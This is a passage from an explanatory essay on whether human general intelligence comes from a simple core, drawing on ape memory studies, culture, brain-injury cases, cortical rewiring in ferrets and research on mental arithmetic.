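But Ayumu had far more practice than the students. Cantlon and Piantadosi's *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) reports that the chimpanzees trained for a year, completing roughly 10,000 trials. Each student had one session. In Silberberg and Kearns's *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (2009), two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising. In Cook and Wilson's *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?* (2010), two students did substantially better than he had after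 training.

In *Primate Memory*, Matsuzawa accepts that practice helps people but says nobody has equalled Ayumu's speed and accuracy on a version of the test with all nine numerals. Ayumu may well be unusually good at taking in a scene at a glance, but that would be a narrow talent, and most of the chimpanzees in the experiment did not have it to the same degree.

Estimates of how much chimpanzees can keep in mind while working on a problem vary widely, and evidently depend a good deal on the task. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, estimate one to three items, compared with five to nine for adult humans, and judge that chimpanzees perform like children of four or five. Read first derived the chimpanzee figure by analysing how they crack nuts. In a more direct test described in The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably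 similar to our own*, the best chimpanzees remembered at least four items, and one remembered more than seven.

### A general factor in mice, monkeys and pigeons

In people, the g factor typically accounts for about 40 percent of the differences in scores on mental tests. If animals show a similar factor, general ability of some kind is much older than humanity.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the evidence and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. *A Modular Mind?* cites mouse studies in which a general factor accounted for 23 to 44 percent of the variation, and *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a general factor in dogs and some birds. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) later reported evidence for one in pigeons, in *Evidence for a general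 cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

A statistical factor isn't necessarily intelligence, though. Burkart and colleagues want researchers to show that it is associated with reasoning and flexible behaviour, which rodent studies increasingly do and primate studies mostly do not. The factor could instead reflect a simple skill that many animal tests require, such as learning which object comes with food. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, mentions this possibility and adds that the estimate of the factor can depend on which tasks are chosen. It is also unclear how reliable the individual scores are. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (2023) says that earlier researchers rarely established whether the same animals would get the same results a second time.

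Burkart and colleagues also describe a model in which g arises without any common capacity. In this model, a young animal starts with separate mental processes that help one another develop. Better memory helps with language, for example, and language helps with memory. By adulthood, individuals who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others.

Burkart and colleagues think that the minds of humans and other vertebrates combine inborn modules with learned ones, in different proportions. The inborn modules have fixed content and develop more or less automatically. An animal builds the learned ones by using its general intelligence to learn a skill and then practising until the skill becomes automatic. The two kinds look much alike from the outside. This account is close to that of an adaptable learner with some built-in abilities.

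If they are right, our ape ancestors already had some general intelligence, and evolution gave humans more. But a factor that explains differences within a species, whether human or animal, doesn't necessarily explain why humans are so far ahead of other species.

### One new ability, or more capacity

Many psychologists and linguists have looked for a single new ability that set humans apart. Ideally, it would be useful in every field, which would support the unity claim, and simple, which would support the short-description claim. Recursion, which means applying an operation to its own results, comes closest to being both. For example, a speaker can put the sentence “it is raining” inside “Mary thinks that it is raining”, and then put the result inside a longer sentence. In one version of the theory, a single mutation let people join any two elements into a new unit and keep joining such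 units without limit.

Cantlon and Piantadosi doubt that recursion can explain so much. Some languages do not embed sentences in this way, and people lose track after about two levels in sentences such as “the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped”. Other species also seem capable of hierarchical thinking. In an experiment with sequences of symbols, American and Amazonian adults and American children tended to extend the sequences hierarchically. Macaques needed extra training before they did so, and crows and their relatives did at least as well as macaques. Children with better working memory were more likely to extend the sequences hierarchically.

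Another candidate is relational reasoning, which means comparing one relation with another, as in “a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse”. Apes and young children usually fail at this. But chimpanzees that have learned a token for “same” or “different” can succeed, and so can children under four when an adult supplies the word. Relational reasoning therefore looks more like an ability that gets easier with the right tools than one a species either has or lacks. The social skills Herrmann and colleagues emphasise are a third candidate, and apes show at least simple forms of these too.

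Cantlon and Piantadosi also object that the rival theories cannot all be right about which single ability was decisive, though one of them still could be. Their better argument is that humans outdo other primates at tasks that none of these theories is about, such as remembering pictures or learning an arbitrary rule about wooden blocks. They therefore propose that evolution increased the human brain's information capacity, which is how much information it can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. They attribute the increase to the greater number and density of neurons in the cortex.

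| Task | Humans | Other primates |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to choose the odd one of three objects (90% correct) | 203 trials at ages 3–5; 96 at age 6 | 2,208 trials for chimpanzees; 3,508 for monkeys |
| Learning to tell sequences apart (90% correct) | 30 trials | 400 trials for macaques |
| Repeating a series of positions | Up to six positions | Three or four for baboons |
| Learning to recognise pictures | More than 2,500 in five hours | 3,500–5,000 in three to five years for baboons |

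The children do much better in every test, but the comparisons have a weakness much like the one in Ayumu's case. A five-year-old choosing the odd object already has words for "same" and "different", and has probably played games in which an adult has a rule in mind, whereas a chimpanzee has to discover that there is a rule at all. So some of the child's speed probably comes from what others have taught her rather than from greater brain capacity.

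Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that more memory could produce a new kind of ability. In the sequence ABAB, for example, a mind must hold four items at once to notice that AB occurs twice. More generally, they ask when a rule is shorter than the data it describes. The nine letters “abbabbabb” have a shorter description, “abb three times”. Very short sequences usually have no shorter description, so even an ideal learner can only memorise them. In their computer model, rules became useful once the learner could hold more than about four or five items. A modest increase in memory around that point would make many patterns learnable at once, in language, tool-making and social life.

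They support this with a theorem about computers. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log(*n*)), where *n* is the length of its input, the machine can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. It cannot, for instance, check whether a run of *a*s is followed by an equal number of *b*s. The theorem is only an analogy for brains, because it concerns how memory grows with the input, and any brain's memory has a fixed limit. By the theorem's standard, humans and chimpanzees without paper would both be limited to the simplest class.

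The theory only partly fits Herrmann's results. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a view that an ape can do anything a child can until the child is about three, which would explain why apes and children tied on physical tasks. They argue that children did better on social tasks because learning by watching takes more capacity than learning alone, since the watcher cannot set the pace. In one experiment with a puzzle box, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied solutions with one or two steps, but only children copied one with three. Herrmann's copying task was simple, yet chimpanzees succeeded only 10 percent of the time. When a person showed them how to open a plastic tube, they tried to bite or break it open, according to the Los Angeles Times. They seem to have failed more because they weren't interested in how the person had opened it than because they lacked memory.

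If greater capacity is the right explanation, the unity claim is true in an unexpected sense. Humans' abilities in different fields would all depend on a larger supply of the same resource, and there might be no new method of thinking to discover.

### Accumulated knowledge

Other writers think the gap between humans and apes comes from culture rather than individual brains. An educated adult and a wild chimpanzee belong to different species, but the adult can also draw on thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, while the chimpanzee has almost none. Most people can learn arithmetic with Arabic numerals, but very few would have invented them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who made the best-known case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success*, points to European explorers who, lacking local knowledge, died in places where the inhabitants lived comfortably.

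Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, identifies two things that people have and chimpanzees lack altogether: a symbolic language for complex ideas, and technology that improves from one generation to the next. He argues that most of this gap opened between early humans and modern ones. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn physics but nobody to teach it to them. (Vinding also says that chimpanzees have better working memory than people, which the tests of practised students had already cast doubt on.)

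Apes have culture too, but it does not accumulate on the human scale. Kalan and Tennie say that the existence of ape culture is now largely uncontroversial and that researchers have documented it in every species of great ape. Matsuzawa describes how chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea crack oil-palm nuts with a stone hammer and anvil, a skill the young acquire at four or five after years of watching their elders. Chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania have the same nuts and stones, but nobody has seen them crack the nuts. The adults at Bossou let the young watch and steal food but do not actively teach. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) likewise finds little evidence of explicit teaching in apes, though Kalan and Tennie cite a few cases in which an ape puts itself at a disadvantage so that another can learn.

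The economist Robin Hanson explains in *Debating Yudkowsky* how this could happen without any great difference in brain design. He argues that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wide travel gave people more use for it.

Simple arithmetic shows why such a threshold might exist. Suppose that each generation keeps a share *r* of the techniques it inherits and adds eight new ones for every 100 it inherits. Each generation then has *r* + 0.08 times as many techniques as the one before. If a group keeps 90 percent, the multiplier is 0.98, and after 100 generations it has about 13 percent of its original number. If it keeps 94 percent, the multiplier is 1.02, and it has about seven times its original number. In this example, a small difference in how well people learn from their elders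 determines whether their group builds up a rich technology or loses most of what it had.

The same arithmetic can describe a human group that loses skills. Henrich gives examples of peoples who lost complex technology, such as boats, after their numbers fell and they became isolated. With fewer learners, it is more likely that nobody masters a difficult skill before the last expert dies, so *r* falls. The people's brains had not changed, which is good evidence that we cannot infer a group's intelligence from its technology. A group that has forgotten how to build boats still differs from a group of chimpanzees, because its children learn a full language and could learn to build boats from anyone who still knew how.

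### Apes raised among people

If accumulated knowledge were the only difference between apes and people, an ape raised with access to it should end up much like a person. Researchers have tried giving apes this access in several ways, and apes do benefit. Kalan and Tennie report that early experience with humans makes orangutans more curious and more inclined to explore. Trainers have taught apes to imitate on command, and brain scans before and after showed changes that matched the improvement. Even ordinary zoo life may have an effect, since orangutans in zoos watch one another closely more often than wild ones do.

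Matsuzawa's long project with Ai, Ayumu's mother, shows how much a chimpanzee can learn through teaching. Ai learned symbols for objects, colours and numbers, and when shown five red pencils she could give the colour, the object and the number. She also learned to recognise all 26 capital letters. But she needed 57 daily sessions to learn the names of the first eight objects, and two other young chimpanzees needed 83 and 104. Humans learn tens of thousands of words by adulthood, mostly without such lessons.

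Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a closer comparison between a bonobo and a two-year-old child. Both had been learning to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand spoken English since they were three months old. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced. It could follow new instructions and distinguish a request to put water in the Coke from a request to put Coke in the water. It had trouble with longer requests for two things at once, such as giving somebody both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

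This is only one pair, and an ape in a human home is still growing up among another species. But other language-trained apes with more than four years' experience also averaged only about 1.6 words per utterance, roughly the level of a two-year-old child. The bonobo had a keyboard, so its inability to speak was not what held it back. Disobedience was not the obstacle either, since the bonobo carried out instructions but struggled with long ones. Hanson suggests disobedience as a reason why chimpanzees cannot do even simple jobs in human society, saying that most animals refuse orders they are clever enough to understand.

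Culture therefore cannot explain the whole gap between apes and humans, and something about the learner must also differ. Culture accounts for most of what separates an educated adult from her distant ancestors, but an ape with similar access to it falls behind a human child within a few years. The matching experiment would be to raise a child without any culture, but that would be cruel, and the neglect would damage the child in other ways too. Herrmann and colleagues expect that such a child would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

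### Culture as the simple addition

A defender of the simple core can accept most of this and reply that the capacity for culture is itself the core. Herrmann and colleagues describe early social skills as a "bootstrap" for the rest of human thinking. A child who readily copies others and attends to what they mean can learn arithmetic, law and shipbuilding in the same way, which would also account for Yudkowsky's observation. Given Hanson's threshold, the biological change could also have been slight, perhaps a longer childhood, a stronger urge to imitate or a somewhat better memory for what others do.

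This reply makes the small-difference claim more plausible, but it only partly supports the unity claim. Learning from others explains how a skill spreads, but not how someone first acquired it. Somebody had to build the first boat, and somebody has to notice when a new design is better. If people had gained only the ability to imitate, they would have kept copying the same few techniques.

The short-description claim is weaker. To learn from a demonstration, a child has to recognise what the adult is trying to achieve, ignore irrelevant movements and translate the rest to her own body. Apes already do some of each, so evolution may have had little to add, but someone starting without an ape's abilities would have to specify all three.

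There may also have been no single addition. Henrich argues that culture and biology changed each other over a very long time. Once people knew how to cook and grind food, they could manage with smaller stomachs and feed larger brains, which could learn more techniques, including better ways to prepare food. Cantlon and Piantadosi give a similar account, in which an increasingly demanding culture favoured people with greater capacity. On these accounts, culture partly produced the difference between a chimpanzee and a human newborn, through many small steps, none of which need have looked like the arrival of general intelligence.

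## Specialised regions in the human brain

A larger cortex could run one general method of thinking or many specialised ones, and comparing people with apes cannot show which. Brain injuries provide more direct evidence. Some patients can no longer recognise faces but can still tell similar cars apart, which is hard to explain if a single system does all the recognising. Yet cortex can also take on work it does not normally do, as when people born blind use their visual cortex to read Braille.

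### The case for a mind made of modules

A module in Fodor's sense has other features besides a private store of information. It handles a narrow range of inputs, starts up whether or not the person wants it to, finishes within about half a second, and produces a fairly simple result without making the steps in between available. It also has its own circuitry in the brain, fails in a characteristic way after injury, and develops on a typical schedule. Understanding speech is a good example, since an English speaker cannot choose to hear English as mere noise. A system needs only most of Fodor's nine features, to a fair degree, to count as a module.

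He exempted reasoning, but Cosmides and Tooby (1994) did not. In *Origins of domain specificity*, they argue that a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could never have evolved. They start with the body, where the heart pumps blood and the liver removes poisons because a single organ would do both jobs badly. Similarly, vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard, dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up and search the grass for a snake, so it would not know what to do if it heard a single all-purpose call.

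They add three arguments specifically against general learning. One is that trial and error needs a definition of error, and no single definition works everywhere. In evolutionary terms, it is a mistake to have sex with a brother but also a mistake to refuse to help him, so a learner could not rely on a general rule about brothers.

Another is that one lifetime is too short to discover some of the rules. According to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a tendency to help relatives spreads when *C* < *rB*, where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* the benefit to the relative and *r* how closely they are related (½ for full siblings). Suppose that helping her brother would reduce a woman's reproductive success by 3 units and raise his by 4. By Hamilton's rule she should refuse, because 3 is more than half of 4. But her brother does better if the woman helps, and so does their mother, who is equally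 related to both. The woman cannot observe the effect on later generations, and her family has an interest in teaching her the wrong rule. Natural selection can still find the right one, because it in effect tests different rules on millions of individuals.

The remaining argument is that a mind without any built-in sense of what is relevant would have to consider every possible plan. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion plans.

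The arguments about error and lifetimes are good, but they mostly concern what a creature wants. A child could be born with an aversion to incest and a fondness for her siblings and still use one method to learn about plants, tools and numbers. The argument about possibilities rules out only a learner that starts with no assumptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a system can have access to everything it knows without searching all of it, and a few general devices with a library of specialised programs might solve our ancestors' problems as well as a large set of separate devices. Cosmides and Tooby themselves allow that some mechanisms may be general, provided they work among specialised ones.

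In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby use an idea from the psychologist William James to explain how a mind made of specialised parts could be good at things it did not evolve for. James thought that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts, not fewer. Each instinct solves one type of problem, and linking many of them together widens the range of problems a person can solve. On this view, nobody has a module for chess or statistics, and people do both with an improvised mixture of abilities that evolved for other purposes.

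Something still has to send each problem to the right specialist and combine the results, and Fodor argued that it would have to be general. The encyclopedia describes two replies. The specialists might share a workspace and each pick out only the inputs that suit it, much as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. Or language might combine their results, since a sentence can bring together ideas from any field.

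### Losing faces and losing objects

A patient known as CK suffered a head injury in a road accident while jogging in 1988. Afterwards he could see clearly and draw well from memory, but he could hardly read or recognise objects by sight. He mistook a pen in a marble holder for a trophy, and could no longer tell apart the thousands of toy soldiers he had collected since childhood. He still recognised faces normally, and once recognised one of the researchers in a gym shower before the researcher recognised him.

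Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997), in *What is special about face recognition?*, tested CK in 19 experiments. He identified 66 famous people in one set of photographs and 53 in another, while the comparison group averaged 54 in both. Twenty minutes after seeing 16 new faces, he remembered about as many as healthy young adults did. When he looked at a face composed of objects, he saw the face but seldom noticed the objects. He did far worse than the comparison group, however, when faces were upside down or in pieces. The researchers concluded that one system recognises upright faces as wholes, while another, which CK had lost, puts objects together from their parts and helps with faces when the face system cannot recognise them alone.

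Other patients have the reverse problem, called prosopagnosia or face blindness. Some can still distinguish individual cars, glasses or even sheep, so their trouble is not simply with telling similar things apart.

Face blindness alone would be weak evidence for a face module, because faces might be harder to recognise than objects. Suppose a single system recognises everything, and an object takes 5 units of its capacity while a face takes 8. An injury that leaves 6 units would abolish face recognition but spare object recognition. No injury to this system could do the opposite, as CK's injury did. Psychologists call such a pair of opposite cases a double dissociation. Chater and Ganis (1991) illustrate the logic with broken limbs. Some patients can walk but not run, and presumably none can run but not walk, because both use the legs. A broken leg stops someone running but not throwing,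 while a broken arm can do the reverse, so running and throwing must depend on different parts of the body.

Two opposite cases still do not prove that there are two modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged an artificial neural network that had learned to read both concrete and abstract words. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, damage to one set of connections mainly affected abstract words and damage to another mainly affected concrete ones, though the network used both sets for both kinds of word. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, got apparent double dissociations from a network with only one mechanism. They attribute these results to chance, since among many damaged networks a few will happen to do unusually well on one task and badly on another. Chance could plausibly explain small differences in a patient's scores,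 but it is much less plausible for CK, who recognised faces normally but did no better than guessing with the aircraft he had once known well.

Face blindness is also less specific to faces than the clearest cases suggest. Many people have it from early life without any brain injury, and *Congenital prosopagnosia without object agnosia?* (Geskin and Behrmann, 2017) reviews the literature on them. *Progress in perceptual research* reports that a review of 238 such people found that most also had some difficulty with objects, although a smaller number seemed to have none. Gerlach and Starrfelt had earlier found trouble with both in a group of 10, but when they repeated the work with 21 other people, the problem was confined to faces (*Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition*, 2024). Face and object recognition probably rely on some shared brain mechanisms and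 some separate ones.

### What a face region is for

The fusiform face area, the brain area most closely associated with faces, might be an area for expertise. Adults have spent their lives telling faces apart, and the area also responds to cars and birds. Psychologists have tested this idea with greebles, computer-generated figures that resemble one another about as closely as faces do. Rezlescu, Barton and colleagues (2014), in *Normal Acquisition of Expertise with Greebles in Two Cases of Acquired Prosopagnosia*, trained two face-blind patients to recognise individual greebles. Both learned normally but did very badly in equivalent training with faces. If face recognition were just a form of expertise, they should have done badly at both, though laboratory training is hardly comparable to a lifetime of looking at people.

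A brain region that handles only faces need not be inborn. Reading is the best evidence for this, because humans did not evolve to read. *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury* (Robotham and Starrfelt, 2017) discusses patients who can no longer read but still recognise faces, and others with the reverse problem. Critics suspect that more sensitive tests would reveal problems with both abilities in every patient. If the selective cases are real, however, an injury can selectively remove a skill learned at school, just as it can remove one that may have evolved. This pattern, called a double dissociation, can therefore show that two abilities are separate in an adult, but not how they became separate.

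Infants' face recognition also depends heavily on experience. At six months, babies are about as good at telling monkeys' faces apart as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* also describes tests in which white infants recognised faces from four ethnic groups at three months, only white and Chinese faces at six months, and only white faces at nine months. Psychologists call this perceptual narrowing. The essay argues that it is strong evidence against general algorithms for perception, because a fully general face recogniser would not narrow.

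The narrowing is evidence against the idea that the mind applies one unchanging process to everything. But we would expect it of an adaptable learner, which gets better at distinguishing what it often sees and may lose the ability to make distinctions it never needs.

Experiments on monkeys suggest that both inheritance and experience matter. Yoichi Sugita kept infant monkeys from seeing any faces for six months to two years. When he then showed them pictures, they preferred faces to objects and could tell individual faces apart, and their ability later narrowed to whichever species' faces they saw first. Margaret Livingstone's group raised monkeys in a similar way and scanned their brains. These monkeys had not developed the usual face regions, and they looked more at hands than at faces. Perhaps evolution provides a rough preference for faces, and a monkey needs to see many of them before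 part of its cortex specialises.

### Language and difficult thinking

Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury, can still reason, which is evidence against the idea that language is what combines ideas from different fields. Rosemary Varley and her colleagues studied three men with aphasia so severe that they could not use word order to work out who had done what to whom. The men could still do calculations with brackets and subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered. Other people with severe aphasia can play chess. Evelina Fedorenko's group has also found, using brain scans, that the regions that respond strongly to sentences respond little or not at all to mental arithmetic.

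These patients learned arithmetic and chess before they lost language, and may well have needed language to learn them. But adults evidently don't need working language regions to reason with what they have learned, so language cannot be the only thing that links the brain's specialised regions.

A better candidate is the multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes named by John Duncan. It becomes more active when almost any task gets harder, whether remembering locations, doing sums or resisting a habitual response. Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher found the same regions active across seven tasks. Injuries also suggest the network matters for general ability. Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and their colleagues found that patients who had lost more of it did worse on tests of solving unfamiliar problems, while damage elsewhere made much less difference.

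This would probably have surprised Fodor, who expected general thinking to have no distinctive place in the brain. The network has a definite location but helps with tasks that have very little in common, so it is the best evidence from brain scans for the unity claim.

It does not prove the claim, though. Duncan suggests that the network divides a problem into steps and keeps the rest of the brain focused on the current one. This would make it a coordinator, which a mind made of specialists also needs. The network could also help to explain the g factor, which critics cite as evidence against a modular mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers the reply that modules may share parts. If many specialists rely on the same network, people whose network works well will tend to do better at everything, even though the specialists remain distinct.

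### Cortex that changes its job

Experiments on ferrets suggest that evolution did not fit each part of the cortex for only one task. In a study published in 2000, Jitendra Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes towards the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. It developed cells that respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Researchers from the same laboratory also trained rewired ferrets to go to one spout when they saw a light and another when they heard a sound. When a light reached only the rewired cortex, the animals went to the spout for light, which showed that they could see with it, though less well than with normal visual cortex.

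In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. It also seems to contribute to the reading, because they make mistakes when magnetic pulses briefly disrupt it. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they also interpret mostly with the visual cortex.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, bases a theory on such cases in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He thinks a person inherits a learning method, a system of rewards, a rough layout for the brain and a small library of simple circuits, but learns every significant mental skill. He compares the brain to hardware and the mind to software that the brain writes for itself. In his view, a blind person's visual cortex can process echoes because the same learning method develops skills suited to whatever data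 it receives.

He argues partly from the size of the genome, which could specify every connection in a worm's brain of a few hundred neurons but not in a human brain. Genes can instead encode a small piece of cortex that is repeated many times. The first visual area of the human cortex has around 200 million neurons, but its genetic plan need not be longer than the plan for a much smaller area.

Cannell also proposes that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, connect the learned skills. In his simplified model, they switch the connections between cortical regions on and off. *N* regions have *N*² possible connections, and a controller in which every switch could influence every other would need (*N*²)² links of its own. For 100 regions that is 100 million links, which he considers about the practical limit, although a sparser controller would need far fewer. He admits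 that nobody knows whether the basal ganglia work quite this way.

A commenter on the essay objected that Cannell had not addressed the main evidence for inborn modules. Specialised regions lie in much the same places in different people, and even in different species. Damage to them can cause lasting and specific disabilities, and many mammals can perform complex behaviour almost from birth. The commenter suspected that general learning was an inefficient fallback for when the specialised machinery fails.

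Cannell replied that damage to hardware also destroys the software stored in it, so lasting disabilities are compatible with either theory. He might have added that nerves from the eyes and ears reach the cortex at the same places in nearly everyone, which would lead a general learner to develop specialised regions in similar places. On newborn animals, he argued that species with small brains and short lives gain less from learning and so rely more on inborn circuits outside the cortex. He called the rewiring evidence decisive against inborn specialised circuits in the cortex.

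Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that cortex does not acquire a really new function in classic examples such as the ferrets and the blind Braille readers. They think experience instead strengthens abilities and connections that a region already had. Vision, touch and hearing all involve finding patterns in space and time, so a region built for one may be fairly well suited to another.

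The case of a boy known as Adam is harder for Cannell to explain. Meningitis when he was one day old damaged the areas on both sides of his brain where face regions normally develop. When Martha Farah and her colleagues tested him at 16, he was severely face-blind, although he was much better at recognising objects. If any piece of cortex could learn any skill, healthy cortex elsewhere in his brain should have learned to recognise faces in those 16 years. Language seems to move more easily, since children who lose the left half of the brain early in life usually develop language in the right half.

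### Specialists that learning can produce

Specialised regions in adults are weak evidence against a simple core, because an adaptable learner would have them too. Evidence about how the regions arise is more useful. Reading, the ferrets and the monkeys that never developed face regions support learned specialisation, while Adam's case and the monkeys that preferred faces before they had seen any support inborn specialisation. Most likely, the cortex has a widely useful way of learning, but its regions differ from birth in their inputs and connections and therefore in what they can learn well.

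This evidence counts against the idea that people think about everything with one unchanging process. It is compatible with the unity claim if the common capacity is a way of learning, perhaps together with the multiple-demand network. It also gives some support to the short-description claim, since a learning rule that many regions share would need describing only once. The description would still have to include the reward system and the initial wiring, and Adam's case suggests that at least some of the wiring is hard to replace.

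If a region of ferret cortex that normally processes sound can learn to process vision, then much of this learning method is probably common to mammals, including chimpanzees. Under the small-difference claim, the human advantage would then have to come from something else, such as how much cortex there is to train, how long childhood lasts or how much other people have to teach.

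## How people do arithmetic in their heads

Long multiplication, like reading, is too recent for the brain to have evolved to do it. Most adults can still multiply 37 by 24 without paper, but they are slow and often get it wrong. Researchers have worked out in some detail which parts people remember and which they calculate, so arithmetic is a good test of whether one general capacity can handle tasks that no part of the brain evolved for.

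### One multiplication, step by step

People usually multiply in their heads using the method children learn at school. To multiply 37 by 24, they multiply 37 by 4 and 37 by 20, then add the results.

| Step | Recalled from the times tables | Calculated | Held in working memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 7 = 28 | | 8, carry 2 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 + 2 = 14 | 148 |
| 3 | 2 × 7 = 14 | | 148; also 4, carry 1 |
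| 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 + 1 = 7, then shift 74 one place to get 740 | 148 and 740 |
| 5 | | 148 + 740, column by column | 888 |

The person recalls four products from the times tables, and the rest is small additions and keeping track of steps and intermediate results. The third step puts the most strain on working memory, which people use to keep a few things in mind and change them as they go. The person has to keep 148 in mind while producing the digits of another number, and also remember what comes next.

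Some people would use a shortcut to multiply 37 by 24. Anyone who knows that 3 × 37 is 111 can treat 24 as 3 × 8 and get 8 × 111 = 888. Rounding 37 up to 40 also works, since 40 × 24 is 960 and subtracting 3 × 24 = 72 gives 888. Both methods leave less to remember, but the person has to notice them.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic*, asked 47 people, most of them students at a Taiwanese university, to do 80 multiplications each in their heads, with no time limit. The last column below is the success rate each step would need to produce the observed result if all steps were equally hard.

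| Example | Minimum number of steps | Correct answers | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 × 4 | 2 | 92% | 96% |
| 356 × 4 | 3 | 86% | 95% |
| 3567 × 4 | 4 | 73% | 92% |
| 35 × 67 | 5 | 60% | 90% |

If longer problems were harder only because they had more steps, the last column would stay at 96 percent, and people would get about 80 percent of the two-digit by two-digit problems right, but they got 60 percent. Part of the shortfall may come from carrying, which the step count leaves out, but we would also expect a shortfall if each result a person has to hold in memory makes the next step less reliable. The best third of the group got 78 percent of these problems right, and the weakest third got 40 percent.

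People who made more mistakes tended to take longer. In a second experiment, Han and colleagues allowed people up to 50 seconds to answer each problem, such as 35 × 4 or 3567 × 4.

A textbook circuit that can multiply any two two-digit numbers has about 260 logic gates, or roughly 1,500 transistors, and finishes in less than a millionth of a second. The parts of the brain that become active during mental arithmetic probably contain billions of neurons. The comparison is a little unfair, because the person must first recognise some marks as digits, and most of those neurons also do other things, while the circuit can only multiply. Brains seem much better suited to approximate judgements than to exact ones, which may be why people rely so heavily on memorised answers.

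### Recalling an answer and working it out

People can get the answer to a sum such as 7 + 6 in two ways. One is retrieval, which means remembering the answer. The other is following a procedure, such as counting up six from 7, or adding 3 to reach 10 and then adding the remaining 3. Psychologists call the second procedure decomposition.

Researchers test how much each method depends on working memory by giving people a second task to do at the same time. Imbo and Vandierendonck had people remember and repeat strings of letters while adding and subtracting. This interfered with counting and decomposition but not with retrieval.

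Hubber, Gilmore and Cragg (2014), in *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, used a visual task instead. They told adults which method to use for each set of additions, while boxes around the problem turned red one at a time. In the easy version, people clicked whenever a particular box turned red. In the hard version, they clicked whenever the red returned to its position from two turns earlier, so they had to keep updating what they remembered. The hard version slowed all three methods, counting most of all. A second experiment suggested that controlling attention mattered much more than remembering locations. Retrieving an answer from memory therefore takes some attention too, though there are fewer intermediate results to lose.

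People who practise a set of problems such as 3 × 18 start with the school method, which puts a heavy load on working memory, and end up recalling almost every answer with hardly any load. Recall also helps to explain why some operations are easier than others, since children learn multiplication tables by heart but usually work out subtractions. In *The Influence of verbalization on the pattern of cortical activation*, people took 766 milliseconds over multiplication problems and got 4.6 percent wrong, compared with 904 milliseconds and 9.1 percent for subtraction.

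The working memory used in mental arithmetic does not seem to be reserved for numbers. In their second experiment, Han and colleagues had 53 people track dots moving around several frames. Success at this correlated at 0.47 with success at mental multiplication, almost the same as for a task made up of small additions and subtractions (0.46). Remembering the larger of two digits, which involves numbers but no calculation, correlated at only 0.17. The ability to keep changing what one has in mind was apparently what mattered, though only for the harder multiplications. A similar task with the names of animals gave a weaker correlation that was not statistically significant, so this memory may be less general than the dot-tracking result suggests.

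### The arithmetic network

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the brain represents numbers in three ways, an idea known as the triple-code model. A visual code lets a person recognise written digits, such as “37”. A verbal code represents number words and facts learned by rote, such as “four sevens are twenty-eight”. The third code represents rough size, and could let the person estimate that 37 × 24 is somewhat less than 1,000.

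*Impaired Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in an Adult with Developmental Dyscalculia* (Göbel, Terry and colleagues, 2022) describes where the model places two of these codes. The code for size depends on the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe on each side of the brain. The left angular gyrus, a little lower down, and the language areas support the verbal code. Brain scans have largely supported this part of the model, but later work suggests that the angular gyrus becomes more active as people learn all kinds of material, so it may not store number facts as such.

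Brain scans are too slow to show the order in which regions become active. In *Temporal order of activations and interactions during arithmetic calculations*, Kalinova, Kerkova and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 20 candidates for epilepsy surgery. Each person saw a problem such as 8 − 3 + 2 one symbol at a time, followed by a proposed answer to accept or reject. There is nothing to calculate when the first number appears, so the researchers could compare recognising a number with calculating with it.

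Visual regions at the back and underside of the brain responded first, with a peak about 200 milliseconds after each number appeared. Parietal regions, including the intraparietal sulcus, came next. From the second number onwards, regions that deal with movement and parts of the frontal lobes followed, perhaps because people now had to keep a running total. (The movement regions may be a trace of learning to count on fingers.)

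The intraparietal sulcus had the strongest and longest response, which grew from one number to the next. It responded in much the same way to digits, number words, dice patterns and pictures of fingers, as we would expect if it encodes how large a number is. It was also the only region that responded more strongly when a sum crossed into the next ten, as in 45 + 6. The evidence for a visual code was weaker, because the region that supposedly specialises in written digits did not respond more strongly to them than to other formats.

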